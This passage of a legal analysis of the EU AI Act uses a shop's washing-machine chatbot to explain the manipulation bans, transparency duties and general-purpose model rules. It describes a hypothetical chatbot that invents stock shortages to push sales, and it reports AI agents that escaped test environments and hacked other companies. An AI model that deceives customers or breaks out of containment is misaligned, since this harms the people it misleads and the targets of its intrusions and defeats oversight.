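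Ebers thinks the Commission can fix much of this without a new law. It could use its powers to revise Annex III and the exemption based on evidence and a published method, with benefits as a separate criterion. Benefits are now only one of the factors it must consider when it adds a use. It could also issue guidelines on overlaps with other laws and on applying the requirements more lightly to predictable software than to machine learning. Where two laws contradict each other, Ebers accepts that only the legislators can resolve the conflict. The Commission's draft from May gives many examples of classification, but it mainly explains the existing categories and doesn't supply the missing evidence for them.

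Most of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of regulating by risk but had trouble with the classes. Some couldn't tell whether their product was high-risk, and others doubted that anyone can determine a risk before knowing the context of use. Some reported avoiding high-risk products. Tiplu sells a tool for writing medical letters that isn't a medical device, yet hospitals asked in their tenders for a promise that it would meet all present and future legal requirements. Civil society organisations worried instead that vague exemptions would let providers opt out. The interviews took place before the Commission published its examples, so some of this confusion may have eased.

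If providers classified their own systems case by case, Smuha and Yeung's objection to companies judging their own risks would apply to the choice of tier as well as to the requirements. If authorities did it, they would have to examine every system in advance, and many were not ready to supervise even the existing high-risk class on time. With a fixed list, a company can find out before development whether it will need the documentation and the tests, and the answer should be the same in Austria as in Germany.

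This predictability depends on the wording of the list. The entry for emergency triage names a type of system, so there is little to dispute about what it covers. The entry for worker management describes ways of using data, so two rota planners that look identical to a nurse can belong to different classes. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III is about 148 pages long, which suggests that determining a system's class is often not simple.

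The list can also change. The Commission could probably add rota planners for hospital wards on its own, under either the employment or the essential services category. But someone would first have to collect evidence that such planners endanger patients, and the Act does not require the provider of an ordinary planner to monitor what happens to patients on the wards.

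## A consumer chatbot: prohibitions, transparency duties and general-purpose models

Suppose an online electronics shop adds a chatbot to its website to advise customers on washing machines, warranties and instalment plans. The shop built it on a general-purpose model rented from an AI company. The AI company is the provider of the model. The shop is the provider of the chatbot, because it put the chatbot into service under its own name, and also its deployer.

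The chatbot isn't high-risk. At a German Science Media Center press briefing in early 2026, the law professor Philipp Hacker, who co-wrote the interview study on simplifying the Act, said that customer contact isn't a high-risk area and that such uses face only transparency requirements. The chatbot would become high-risk if it also assessed whether customers could afford an instalment plan, because Annex III lists credit scoring. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to it either way, as they do to every AI system.

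Wendland's record contains almost nothing on consumer chatbots beyond a mention of ChatGPT in the University of Oldenburg's profile. Searches have found no statement by Wendland on the manipulation ban, Article 50 or the rules for general-purpose models.

### When sales advice becomes manipulation

Suppose the shop trains its chatbot to maximise sales, and the chatbot starts telling hesitant customers that only two machines are left when the warehouse is full. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits this only if it meets four conditions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain. Like the draft on high-risk systems, these guidelines aren't binding.

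First, somebody must market an AI system, put it into service or use it. The shop meets this condition, but the AI company supplies only a model, which isn't a system on its own. If the company also offered its own chatbot, it would have to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation.

Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments added the other two. The original ban would therefore not have covered the false stock claim, because customers can read it. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. In the Commission's view, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they are rated highly in training. A chatbot that sometimes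 makes things up may not count as deceptive, however, if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. A single invented stock figure is therefore probably not a deceptive technique, but inventing a shortage whenever a customer hesitates probably is.

Third, the technique must aim to materially distort behaviour or have that effect. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the average person in the group affected, but they can look at a particular customer if the manipulation is personalised. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, and *Recital 29* says that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The Commission counts recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's own preferences as persuasion,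 unlike secretly reading customers' emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This condition would plausibly be met if customers skipped comparing prices because they believed the last machine was about to be sold.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it only has to be reasonably likely. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. If the chatbot talks 50,000 customers into buying a useless €60 warranty, the shop takes €3 million, but the prohibition probably doesn't apply because nobody loses more than €60. The prohibition is more likely to apply if the chatbot pushes somebody into debts they can't repay.

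Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission thinks over-indebtedness can count as such a situation. Loneliness doesn't count, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The ban also doesn't cover targeting customers by the brand of their phone, even though the brand may reflect their income.

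A breach of either ban can cost the shop up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

The false shortage is probably illegal anyway under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law that bans misleading and aggressive practices likely to change an average consumer's purchasing decision. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* points out that the directive doesn't require significant harm, so it could also cover the €60 warranty if the chatbot misled customers about it.

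### What customers learn under Article 50

The shop must design the chatbot to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. A clear line at the top of the chat window is enough. Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, which helps software detect AI-made text but is invisible to most customers.

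Customers can then discount the chatbot's friendliness and check its claims. They don't learn whether the shop earns more on the machine the chatbot recommends, how it chose that machine or how often its answers are wrong. They can't demand an explanation under the Act, because that right covers only Annex III systems. They also have no general right to speak to a human, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, although the chatbot can't be the only way to contact the shop.

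A labelled chatbot can still breach Article 5's ban on manipulation. The Commission says that labels reduce the risk of deception but that deceptive techniques can work despite them.

A small technical change can move the chatbot into another tier. It would become a high-risk emotion recognition system if it inferred customers' moods from their voices, and the shop would have to tell customers about it. Neither rule would apply if it inferred the same moods from typed words, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, though a customer might well find this equally intrusive.

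### The model behind the chatbot

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it assigned duties mainly according to a system's purpose. At the Science Media Center briefing, Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna who was involved in early work on the Act, said that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed how poorly the draft suited generative AI. She described the later additions as a makeshift repair and questioned whether they would be enough for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

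Under Article 53, the AI company must:

- document the model, its training and its testing for the authorities
- explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The shop benefits most from the second duty, for example if it learns that the model often invents product details. The customer gets only the public summary, which doesn't help much when choosing a washing machine. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

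Under the Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society that is specific to the most capable models. Article 55 says that providers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation, one of the risks listed in the voluntary code of practice for these providers, means distorting the behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which is a much larger harm than overselling warranties.

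The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the number is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The developers of two models from 2024 published their parameter and token counts.

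| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama is at almost four times the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 is at about a third of it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Someone who used the total by mistake would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

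In DeepSeek's own tests, its model nevertheless beat Llama on most benchmarks. Training compute is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can do. Its practical advantage is that a provider can calculate it before training ends, whereas tests of dangerous abilities require a working model. Under the Act, a provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

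The threshold makes no difference to what the shop must tell its customers. Whichever model it uses, Article 50 requires the same notice.

### The Commission's first enforcement case

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first test of the rules came in October, when the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, a matter unrelated to consumer advice.

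Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. This exemption is a serious obstacle for the Commission if the agents ran on unreleased models, but a much weaker defence if the models were already on sale. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an agent that gets out by accident.

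Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month. It is therefore too early to judge how strictly the Commission will apply Chapter V.

### Wendehorst's gaps in consumer protection

Wendehorst supports regulation by risk. In April 2021, days after the Commission published its proposal, she called the approach "very positive" in *The Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and at the 2026 briefing she still considered it important and right. She criticised its categories, however, for neglecting consumers. In *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a study for the Austrian government, she objected that the manipulation ban left out purely economic harm and that the high-risk list included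 credit scoring but not personalised pricing.

She set out her recommendations in the slides *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*. The legislators followed several of them.

| Wendehorst's recommendation | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Extend the manipulation ban to economic harm | Adopted, if the harm is significant |
| Protect people in a vulnerable social or economic situation | Adopted in Article 5(1)(b) |
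| Treat insurers' assessments of individuals as high-risk | Adopted for life and health insurance |
| Treat personalised pricing as high-risk | Not adopted, apart from life and health insurance |
| Add AI that consumers use themselves to the high-risk list | Not adopted as a category |
| Give people a right to an explanation | Adopted for most Annex III systems |
| Let consumer associations bring collective actions | Adopted |
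| Make very large providers manage systemic risks | Partly adopted, for general-purpose models |

Her objection to the bans is now mostly out of date, but part of her objection to the high-risk list still applies. The shop's chatbot could offer each customer a different price without becoming high-risk. In an October 2024 lecture, Wendehorst found several gaps in the final Act, according to the University of Vienna's *AI and Consumer Protection* (2024). The announcement doesn't list them and refers only to the 2021 study for details, so it is unclear which of her original objections she still held.

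A defender of the Act can answer that consumer law covers ordinary shopping. Shops already have to disclose when they have personalised a price automatically, and the ban on misleading practices covers chatbots as well as human sales staff. This is a good answer about the rules themselves, but a breach is harder to prove because each customer sees a different conversation. The Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, so an authority investigating the false shortages may find that the shop kept no record of what the chatbot said.

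### Hacker's objections to the model rules

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, predates the final Act. It argues that regulation should generally focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the model itself, and proposes minimum standards for all large generative models, strict duties for high-risk uses and cooperation between the companies involved. The final Act resembles this proposal in many ways, since Article 53 sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and the high-risk requirements depend on use. However, Article 55 regulates the most powerful models whatever their use.

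The best argument for Article 55 is that some dangers don't depend on an application. The agents that broke into other companies' systems had escaped from test environments, so the danger didn't come from a shop's product. For the washing-machine chatbot, Hacker's argument is more convincing, because the harm comes from the shop's sales targets and hardly at all from the model's general abilities.

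At the 2026 briefing, Hacker also criticised the division of supervision between the AI Office, which is responsible for models, and national authorities, which are responsible for the systems built on them. National authorities were already asking the Commission how to handle cases involving these systems. He welcomed the plan to move supervision of some systems to the AI Office, and legislators adopted it in July. The amendment doesn't affect the electronics shop, because another company developed the model and the shop isn't a very large online platform. A national authority will therefore supervise the chatbot, which seems reasonable given how many shops may have one.

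The other point was sexualised deepfakes, where Hacker found it hard to tell whether a general-purpose model that can produce them breaches Article 55. Banning every such model would remove practically all image generators from the market, so he suggested a ban with an exception for providers that use state-of-the-art safeguards. The July ban on intimate images made without consent is very similar, since it exempts providers who didn't intend such images and took reasonable precautions.

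### Rights or risk tiers

Daniel Leufer, Fanny Hidvégi and Alessia Zornetta raise a more fundamental objection in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the Act departs from the rights-based approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and that this undermines the Act's protection of human rights. Leufer and Hidvégi have worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, and Zornetta studies the regulation of online platforms at the University of California, Los Angeles. The article is undated, but its author notes mention a job that Hidvégi began in April 2024, so it probably appeared around the time of the Act's final text or later.

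Under the GDPR, the shop's customers can ask which personal data it holds about them and object to its use for direct marketing, whether the chatbot is dangerous or harmless. Under the AI Act, most protection depends on the tier, and because the chatbot isn't high-risk, its customers get little more than a notice. Moving a system to a lower tier removes duties for the provider and the protection those duties give the people affected.

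Customers keep their GDPR rights, including the right to see their data, even when a system is in a low tier, because the AI Act leaves data protection law unaffected. Wendehorst considers the "unaffected" formula unrealistic, since the Act has major implications for data protection and companies must apply both laws at once. The Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, even about a system that isn't high-risk. But people have to notice a problem before they can use their individual rights, and a customer who believes the story about the last two washing machines has no reason to ask for anything.

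The reply is weaker where no personal data is involved. If the chatbot gives every anonymous visitor the same misleading advice and stores nothing about them, the GDPR offers little help. The visitor then depends on consumer law, or on Article 5 of the AI Act if the harm is significant.
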